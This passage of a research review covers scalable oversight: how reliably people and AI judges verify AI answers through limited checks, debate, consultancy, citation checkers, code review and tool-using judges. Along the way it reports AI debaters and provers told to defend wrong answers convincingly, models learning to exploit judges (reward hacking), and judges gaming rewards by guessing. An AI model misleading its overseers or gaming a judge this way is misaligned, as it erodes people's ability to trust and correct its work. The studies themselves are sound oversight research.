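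The comparison also depends on an assumption about how mentally demanding the full multiplication is. If it is half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, the single check accepts 3.4% of wrong results and 96.6% of correct ones. It then meets both targets and accepts more correct results than the five small checks do. Nobody has measured these rates in people. Prose arguments may also be harder to split up than a multiplication, a problem that researchers study in experiments on factored evaluation, where each judge sees only part of an argument.

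### Simulations with AI checkers

Zhang and colleagues also used AI models as both prover and verifier. The prover answered a question and gave supporting claims, and the verifier could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest part. They used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

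The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. Dividing the rate for right answers by the rate for wrong ones gives the factor by which an acceptance should multiply the overseer's odds that an answer is right.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
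| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 38% (3 of 8) | 1.5 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

Haiku's acceptance was good evidence on GPQA but no evidence on HLE, possibly because Haiku didn't know enough to challenge the harder answers. An overseer who had measured Haiku's reliability only on GPQA would have trusted it far too much on HLE.

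In two further tests on GPQA, the researchers told Sonnet the right answer and had it defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, accepted the wrong answer 6% of the time. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense, the rate was 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The theorem covers every way of lying, and these tests tried only two. The simulations don't test the theorem itself, because the verifier had no prescribed checks and could accept without asking anything.

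### Measuring the people who check

The stopping rule needs a figure for how reliably people carry out checks, and Huang and colleagues' hidden test claims provided one. A quarter of the items were tests, and four out of five of these contained an error that the researchers had planted, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that went beyond its evidence. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to be paid in full.

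Hidden tests use up checks. Measuring an accuracy of about 61% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 test items, which is too many for the overseer of a single report but feasible for an organization that checks reports regularly. The result is an average, whereas Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires a rate that holds for every check, even when the AI words a false claim to make the check harder. An overseer who uses the average in Zhang and colleagues' formula should treat the resulting 5% as an estimate rather than a limit.

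### Code review at OpenAI

OpenAI has an AI model review every change that its staff propose to its internal code, because AI systems write more code than people can review thoroughly (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). A person still decides what to do about each comment the model makes, so developers' attention is the scarce resource.

The reviewer can aim for high recall (reporting most of the real problems) or high precision (making few false reports). Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that GPT-5 finds many problems if told to list everything, but with much lower precision. This trade-off was already adjustable in CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2024. When it searched harder for bugs in ChatGPT's code, it reported more real bugs but also more imaginary ones.

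Trębacz's rule is that a comment is worth making if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds the effort of verifying it plus the expected loss from being wrong. Suppose a bug would waste ten hours, verifying the comment takes half an hour, and acting on a false comment wastes another hour. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 14% chance of being right. A flaw that would waste only 20 minutes isn't worth a comment even if the reviewer is certain, because verifying the comment would take longer than that.

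OpenAI gave the reviewer access to the whole code base and trained it further, which raised its precision well above that of basic GPT-5. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive, but those reactions are fallible checks. Experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to judge code they weren't responsible for. Trębacz wrote some of the reviewed code and at first dismissed some comments on it, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. A developer who spent five minutes on each comment would have recorded those comments as false alarms.

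Developers have also begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe. This is risky partly because the same model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own mistakes or learn to write code that passes its review. OpenAI monitors how many problems get through and has found few so far, but it can't count problems that nobody has noticed. Having engineers closely study a random sample of approved changes would give a better estimate, for the same reason that Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm occasionally checks answers with confident scores.

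### Fake citations and false alarms

Citation checking shows how much the value of an alarm depends on how common errors are. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, found 53 with fabricated citations. Conferences now use automatic checkers, and at least one has rejected papers over confirmed fakes. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such checkers on 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error, including invented papers, swapped author lists and titles off by a word or two.

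More than half of the references in the test set were fake, but Kim and colleagues consider about 2% realistic for real papers. The table applies the rates they measured to 1,000 citations, 20 of them fake.

| Checker | Fakes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
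| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Rule-based tool, then Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

Even a checker that catches over 90% of fake citations can be wrong nine times out of ten when it flags a citation, because there are 49 real citations for every fake one. Whether a flagged citation is worth checking therefore depends on how many checks the overseer can make. Ten human checks on random citations would find 0.2 fakes on average, compared with about 1.6 for ten checks on citations flagged by Gemini and about one for ten on those flagged by Sonnet. Gemini is the better guide for an overseer with only ten checks, although it misses half the fakes. An overseer with time to check all 176 citations flagged by Sonnet would find nearly twice as many fakes as Gemini can catch.

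Letting GPT-5.1 search databases didn't make its alarms more reliable. No database lists every paper, but the model tended to raise an alarm as soon as one search found nothing. The method in the last row avoids this by using a rule-based tool for the clear cases and Sonnet only for those the tool can't resolve. Kim and colleagues call this result an upper bound, because they developed the tool alongside the test and most of the fakes are artificial.

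False alarm rates can also change after an overseer has measured them. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers published after its training data ended. Rewording the instructions changed some models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same when the instructions were reworded, but it depends on what counts as a fake, and conferences have not agreed on whether to count a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

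For most of the models, swapped authors and slightly altered titles were the hardest errors to detect. An AI could deliberately use those errors to get its own fake citations past the checker, so some random checks on unflagged citations are still necessary. But about ten fakes would remain among the 941 citations that Gemini didn't flag, and ten random checks would find one of them only about 11% of the time.

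## Experiments with human judges

A good checking rule helps only if the overseer follows it, and people may fall back on their own habits instead. Researchers have given people either one check, a few short quotations, or 20 minutes of online research, and measured how often they reached the right verdict.

### One check on two cards

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) turned Glazer and Rubinstein's one-check problem into a card game for 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In a 2023 paper with the same title, they extended the experiment to 540 students and added a version with no checks.

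In each round, a sender sees two cards with values from 1 to 9 and tells a receiver what they are, truthfully or not. The hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11, which happens 44% of the time. Some sessions lowered this threshold to 9, which made 65% of hands good. Depending on the version, the receiver sees no card, picks one to see after hearing the claim, or sees one that the sender picks. The sender earns a point, worth 50 pence, whenever the receiver accepts the hand. The receiver earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Players kept the same role for 30 rounds but changed partners.

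| Who chooses the card | Correct verdicts, bar of 11 | Correct verdicts, bar of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no check) | 52% | 64% |
| Receiver | 78% | 87% |
| Sender | 77% | 83% |
| Best equilibrium with one check | 81% | 89% |

With the bar at 11, one check cut receivers' mistake rate from 48% to 22%. Without the check, receivers did slightly worse than if they had rejected every hand. Receivers who chose which card to check did not do statistically significantly better than those who let the sender choose.

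The two groups made different mistakes, though. With the bar at 11, senders showed their higher card 96% of the time, and receivers then judged mainly by whether it was high enough. Receivers who chose the card themselves checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, and none of them did so every time. They usually accepted the hand if the card matched the claim. They accepted fewer of the bad hands that contained a high card (7 or more), 44% compared with 68% when the sender chose, but more of the bad hands without one, 23% compared with 14%.

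The 2020 paper used the senders' actual claims to calculate how other rules would have done with the bar at 11. Every rule in this table except the first also rejects senders who admit to a bad hand.

| Receiver's rule | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Reject every hand | 56.2% |
| Check the lower claim, accept if true | 75.3% |
| Check either claim at random, accept if true | 79.2% |
| Check the higher claim, accept if true | 83.1% |
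| Check the higher claim, accept if true and at least 7 | 84.8% |
| Best possible response to each claim | 85.3% |

Receivers who chose which claim to check did about as well, at 78%, as random checks. They would have gained most by always checking the higher claim and accepting only if the card was at least 7, which corresponds to the theory's two-thirds bar. The higher claim was better to check because it was more often false. Nearly three-quarters of the bad hands had no high card, so senders who wanted to claim one had to invent it. When a sender claimed a 9 and a 2, checking the 9 and accepting if it was true would have given the right verdict 93% of the time, compared with 44% for doing the same with the 2.

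Senders who lied also tended to claim no more than they needed. A claimed total of exactly 11 came from a good hand only 27% of the time, compared with 65% for higher totals. A receiver who checked at random but demanded a claimed total of at least 12 would have been right 82% of the time instead of 79%. But if receivers had announced that rule, senders could have claimed 12.

The experiment is good evidence that people don't naturally use a scarce check where it helps most. It is weaker evidence of how much one check helps in a long report, because the single check in this experiment was never wrong and covered half of the facts.

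### What a verified quote proves

In a series of reading-comprehension experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a long story. The people or AIs arguing for the answers had read the story, but the judge had seen little or none of it. The evidence consisted of short quotations from the story. In the later experiments, software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story's text exactly.

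This check establishes only that the words are in the story. They may be irrelevant to the question, the next sentence may reverse their meaning, or the character who says them may not be telling the truth. A dishonest debater can therefore mislead the judge using only verified quotes. Debaters choose what to quote, just as the senders chose which card to show, but in a debate an opponent can quote the sentence that was left out.

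The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

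The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out the errors in the wrong ones. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but this didn't help either.

### Longer debates between people

Debate did better in the next experiment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced competitive debaters, who took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could not read the story at all, but they could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote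 at most 1.8% of an average story per round. In consultancy, the single consultant had twice the allowance, so the total was the same.

Extra rounds also lowered the judge's score, which was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. One more round was worth the penalty if it could be expected to raise p from, say, 80% to about 83%.

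Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They also needed less evidence in debates. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, while the average consultancy lasted four rounds and revealed 5.8%. For a story of average length, 3.5% is about 970 characters, or four maximum-length quotes. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim the opponent can't refute becomes more credible even without a quote, while a consultant has to back up every claim. Consultancy was so inefficient that judges would on average have scored higher by giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping.

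In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had not used important evidence when it was needed. A third of the debate mistakes came from judges who stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their minds, before anyone could answer their new reasoning. Requiring one more round in those cases might prevent some of these errors. Judges who were at least 95% sure of a debate verdict were also overconfident, as they were right only 88% of the time.

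The difference between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the team added consultancy partway through the study. Debate worked here and not for Parrish and colleagues, but this later study had longer debates, let judges ask questions and didn't let them read the story. Any of these changes could explain why the two studies got different results.

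### AI debaters and the value of quotes

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, and human judges were about equally accurate in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was poor at choosing evidence. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes.

In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per argument and no separate limit on quotation. The 21 human judges who passed an earlier selection phase each received 47 questions and made 953 judgments in total.

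| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Letting the human judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates. An overseer who set aside verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident could have kept 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those would have been right. The other 35% would be good candidates for a ground-truth check. Judges again went wrong most often because the honest debater made weak arguments, usually because it had chosen poor quotes.

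Khan and colleagues also compared debates with and without quotes, though only with AI judges. Judges were least accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the dishonest side could invent events. They were most accurate when the debaters could only quote, and adding arguments made them less accurate because it let the dishonest side explain the evidence away. Similarly, the human judges in Parrish and colleagues' study did best with excerpts and no arguments.

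Both studies suggest that an overseer should look at the verified evidence before reading the AI's interpretation of it. The overseer may still need the AI's arguments, because although a few sentences can often settle a question about a story, a research report may need an explanation of why a result matters.

### One step per judge

All these judges read the whole exchange. In factored evaluation, each judge sees only one step of an argument, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. If this worked, many people could together judge an argument too long for any one of them. William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organization, tested the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). They wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews, and showed each participant one step without the review or the other steps.

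The method exposed some false claims because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the combined verdicts were unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

Such disagreement adds up quickly over several steps. Suppose an argument has five steps and each judge is right 90% of the time. If one failed step is enough to reject the argument, only 59% of valid arguments pass. Allowing one failed step raises this to 92%, but then 69% of arguments with a single false step also pass, compared with 7% under the strict rule. Having three people judge each step and going with the majority would take 15 judgments and let 87% of valid arguments pass the strict rule, if their mistakes were independent.

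More judges per step wouldn't help when a word changes its meaning between sentences, as "the iceberg" did in the OpenAI trials, because a judge who sees only one sentence can't notice the change.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers often have a prior opinion about the question an AI is answering, whereas few people have one about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. GPT-4o, supplied with relevant sources, argued for or against specific claims, such as one about how well homemade masks block aerosols compared with surgical ones. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds.

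| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Skeptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate helped judges with mainstream views and skeptical judges about equally. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only for the mainstream judges, whom consultants often talked out of correct answers. Among skeptical judges, the 4.7-point difference between the methods could be due to chance.

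The consultancy results show that one-sided evidence can easily mislead people. About half of the judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one when the consultant argued against them. Only 19% of those who started with the wrong answer corrected themselves when the consultant agreed with them. Judges did show some discernment, since 75% of those who started out wrong changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right answer.

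The study covers one subject and a small group of judges. As in the consultancy experiments above, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so trusting it completely was no better than flipping a coin. This makes debate look better than it might in practice, where people usually consult an AI that gives its own best answer, and that answer is often right.

### When the AI is usually right

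In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%. The questions covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each had two possible answers and was hard for people without specialist knowledge.

In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the AI's 75%. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments didn't raise accuracy significantly overall, but it helped on questions where the AI was wrong. The benefit on those questions was found in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs repeating.

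In the second study, people chose what to check. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's list of things to look up, ranked by priority.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and research | 53 or so | 74% |
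| AI answer, research and AI-written list | 53 or so | 73% |
| Research only | 10 | 73% |

After roughly 1,700 hours of research, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer without checking. The list of priorities didn't help, and it made results slightly worse in the first wave of participants. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia and colleagues paid $15 for each correct answer and told participants they could take longer.

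One reason may be the quality of the lists. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions, and half of the high-priority ones, were likely to help someone find the right answer. In an example from the paper, people had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in only one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Looking up both words had top priority on the list. But two of the six suggestions were to check phrases that appeared in both translations, so the results could not favor either one.

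A check of this kind can do harm if it makes the overseer more confident. Suppose the AI's answer is right 75% of the time, and a supporting detail is true 90% of the time whether or not the answer is right. After confirming the detail, the overseer should still be 75% confident in the answer. In the study, however, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what we already believe. Participants may have treated support for any part of the explanation as support for the answer.

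The experiment doesn't prove that knowing the AI's answer caused the problem. Everyone in the two main groups saw the answer, and the ten people who worked without it were too few for a reliable comparison. Those ten scored between 50% and 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. Some of the increase in confidence could also have come from misleading sources. A better test would assign people at random to see the AI's answer before or after their research.

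Recchia and colleagues also questioned a more hopeful result. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to an AI answered hard questions better than either the people or the AI alone. A reanalysis of the data suggested that some people answered factual questions from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the AI's answer. That strategy works only when people know things the AI doesn't, which is much less common with the models of 2026 than with those of 2022.

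A debate with human judges therefore has to beat a stronger baseline than a consultant who is wrong half the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than people who consulted a leading AI that was free to choose its own answer.

### How accuracy depends on the budget

None of these experiments measured human accuracy across several budget levels. The card game came closest by comparing no checks with one, but a second check would have revealed the whole hand. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop, but every extra round carried the same penalty, and the limit on quotes never changed. The COVID-19 debates always had three rounds. In the second wave of the freelancers' study, people could take more than 20 minutes, but few did, and the pay and instructions changed at the same time.

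Khan and colleagues tested debates of one to six rounds, but only with AI judges. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. More rounds bring more argument as well as more evidence, so these results don't show what additional checks alone would do.

The experiments also do not show who should choose the checks. In the card game, the receiver and the sender chose equally well, but nobody compared either of them with an opponent who knew both cards. The freelancers chose their own checks, with or without suggestions from the AI they were checking, and no group checked claims picked at random or by a rival AI. The AI's explanations were only a few paragraphs long, so the results may not carry over to a report with 1,000 claims.

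Researchers could fill much of this gap with the story questions. They could give judges a fixed set of claims about a story, some of them false, and let them verify none, two, five or ten against the text. They could compare checks chosen by the judge, by an opponent and at random to measure how many random checks are as useful as one well-chosen check.

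## Experiments with AI judges

AI judges make it easier to measure how accuracy depends on the number of checks, because a researcher can show a model the same debate repeatedly and change only that number. Their accuracy also matters in itself, since developers already use AI judges to score other models' answers in training.

### Choosing which pixels to reveal

The first debate experiment, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), used no language. The players debated images from MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Guan and colleagues also used in their 2026 rewinding test. The judge was a small image classifier that never saw the whole digit. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total. They could reveal only pixels with ink, and they couldn't alter them.

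| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge was much more accurate with four pixels from a debate than with six random ones, provided the liar had to commit to a digit at the start. The comparison is fairly strict, because the honest player got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible lies. Without commitment, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed.

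The liar still won about 11% of the time with six pixels, although every pixel was true. Most of the ink in a 5 also fits an 8, and most of the ink in a 4 fits a 9, so a liar could reveal only the strokes that the two digits share. The honest player could refute this only by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules didn't allow blank pixels. Successful lies were indeed concentrated on 8s and 9s. Verifying that each piece of evidence is genuine doesn't help if the decisive fact is missing, such as a failed experiment left out of a research report.

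The players came close to perfect play. A search program tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could run the judge on every one. An AI that argues in prose can't test its arguments as thoroughly on a human overseer.

### When a few questions make the judge worse

A small experiment from 2026 varied the number of checks directly. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, then produced 106 questions that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a trading league compared with its rival. The correct answer was that it had strengthened the league, which learned to smelt its own iron while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater had to argue that the league had lost its tin imports and ended up with an inferior metal.

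Two copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated each question for three rounds. The experimenter generated three transcripts per question, or 318 in all. There were two judges, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and an older Llama with eight billion parameters. Each judge saw only the transcript but could ask an oracle whether the description supported an assertion. The oracle was a third copy of Llama 3.3 and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

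| Questions allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 transcripts) | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions than with none. The experimenter read the transcripts that a judge got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

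In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the oracle wrongly rejected something the honest debater had said. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The oracle answered "no", and the judge then trusted the honest debater less.

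In about 80% of the cases with the smaller judge, the oracle correctly confirmed a fact that didn't bear on the answer. Confirming that the league lost its tin imports, for example, doesn't show whether the blockade helped the league overall. The judge still counted the confirmation in favor of the dishonest side. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers may have made the same mistake when research increased their confidence in wrong answers.

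The increase for the larger judge is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than 318 independent transcripts would provide, because the three debates about each question tend to go the same way. If each question counts only once, the rise from 1.9% to 8.8% is barely statistically significant, and none of the smaller judge's increases are. The result for 20 questions is inconclusive. With no dishonest wins in 39 transcripts, the true rate could still be about 7%. Even if it were 5.3%, the same as with five questions, all 39 transcripts would be honest wins about 12% of the time.

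The larger judge also had little to gain from asking questions. Without any, it was wrong about only six of the 318 transcripts, so the oracle could correct at most six verdicts but could turn 312 correct ones wrong. A faulty oracle will often do net harm when the judge already makes so few mistakes. If the oracle's wrong answers caused 60% of the extra mistakes with one question, the dishonest win rate with a perfect oracle would have been about 5% instead of 8.8%, and the remaining increase over the rate without questions could be due to chance.

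The experiment shows that a judge can lose accuracy by treating a fallible check as final or by checking something irrelevant. It doesn't show that accurate checks make judges worse. It is unknown whether stronger models make these mistakes as often. The debaters were small, already dated models, stronger than the smaller judge but only as capable as the larger one. A proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding, would repeat the experiment with a better oracle, larger models and more persuasive debaters. It lists no money raised and no results.

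### When debate helps a weaker judge

In most other experiments, the judge has no oracle and must work out whether the debaters' claims are true. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefit Khan and colleagues had found on one set of reading questions would extend to other subjects. The experiments used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and images, and about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

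Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a stricter test is whether debate beats the judge answering alone. It did when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better still. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't improve significantly, and the weakest judge did worse than alone. Going from one round to three made no significant difference.

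Kenton and colleagues also had the AI argue for the answer it would choose itself. In consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they were much better at noticing wrong answers, though somewhat less likely to accept right ones. Noticing wrong answers is an advantage in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

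*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

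*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a separate write-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports how often the judges worked through the problem themselves instead of summarizing what they had read. The rates cover only correct verdicts.

| Proposer and critic, judge | Judge verified, no critic | Judge verified, with critic | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 14.0 |
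| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

One problem was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected only requests with s below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the bound and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. The judge worked out that the sum must be at least 5 and rejected the program.

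In another case, a critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The gpt-oss judge made a table of tests, filled in the row for n = 0 using a special rule that the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection. Telling a judge which input to check doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it against the program as written.

The critic also has to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the two were about equally good at this. Five pairings are too few to tell whether this, the judge's failure to verify, or general ability explains the results. But both conditions are easy to test on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on a critic. Zhang and colleagues' simulations showed that a judge can be reliable on one set of questions and useless on a harder one, so the tests need to resemble the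 intended use.

In the pairings where the critic helped, removing every argument after the first objection left between 94% and 99% of the verdicts unchanged. An overseer may therefore do better to spend its resources on checking that objection than on hearing more debate.

AI judges can also respond to debate differently from people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. People had more room to improve because they began below 50%. The two models, like the larger judge in the fictional-worlds experiment, were usually right at the start, so a persuasive wrong argument had more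 right answers to overturn.

The models in these debates were not trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues had called such training the most important next step. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge's scoring than ordinary training on AI feedback does. They also cite a study in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

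### Judges that run their own tests

A judge with a search engine or a code interpreter can test some claims without relying on either debater. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes tools that collect evidence, such as a web browser, from tools that verify correctness, such as a theorem prover. The judge can misread a search result, but a completed formal proof leaves less room for misinterpretation, provided it proves the right statement.

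Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave AI judges web search and code execution. In one task, the judges had to pick the more accurate of two long answers, one of which contained factual errors planted by the researchers. With a simple instruction, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a more detailed instruction that asked it to write its own answer first, it scored 78% without tools and 80% with them. On this task, the detailed instruction alone therefore produced most of the improvement that the tools did. Across all the tasks, tools helped in many cases but not all.

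Tools can also make a judge less likely to flag faulty work. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, asked models to decide whether a program solves a competition problem and, if not, to produce an input that breaks it. One test set contained 1,046 faulty programs that had passed the standard tests. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B called 88% of them faulty but could break only 11%. When it could run code, it called only 67% faulty but broke 31%. It may have flagged fewer programs partly because it saw them pass tests, which can easily miss a rare bug.

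On a mixed set, where a third of the programs were correct, the same judge without tools did no better than it would have by rejecting every program. Tools raised its accuracy from 66% to 86% on the easier problems, but only from 65% to 65.3% on the harder ones. Training then raised it to 94% on the easier problems and 85% on the harder ones.

The judge's behavior depended on how it was rewarded in training. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the model went from about five tool calls per program to fewer than one. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could do well by guessing that a program was faulty, like Zarkoob and colleagues' lazy graders, who always report the common grade. Deng and colleagues then gave only 0.05 points for correctly calling a program faulty and 0.75 for an input that broke it, with smaller rewards for steps such as producing a legal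 input. Accepting a correct program still earned the full point without proof, since no input can break a correct program.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead limits the judge to three tool calls and gives full credit only if the verdict is right and the code runs without errors. This limit prevents waste but doesn't train the judge to choose the most informative tests.

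Deng and colleagues also tested their judge with a fixed number of official checks. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, contestants could submit at most 50 programs per problem, and each submission returned a score without an explanation. GPT-OSS-120B had an expected total of 335 points when it revised its programs using official scores alone. When it also used the trained judge's feedback on apparent errors before resubmitting, the expected total rose to 385, above the threshold for a gold medal. Both methods had the same submission limit, but the second also needed computing power to run the judge, which is worthwhile if official checks are scarce and computing power is not.

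Tests written in code can be too rigid when the testing environment has faults. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained AI agents in simulated environments and compared three ways of judging whether they had completed a task. A model that only read the record of the agent's actions was the worst judge. Code that compared the database before and after the agent's work was better but sometimes rejected good work. A model that was given the code's results worked best.

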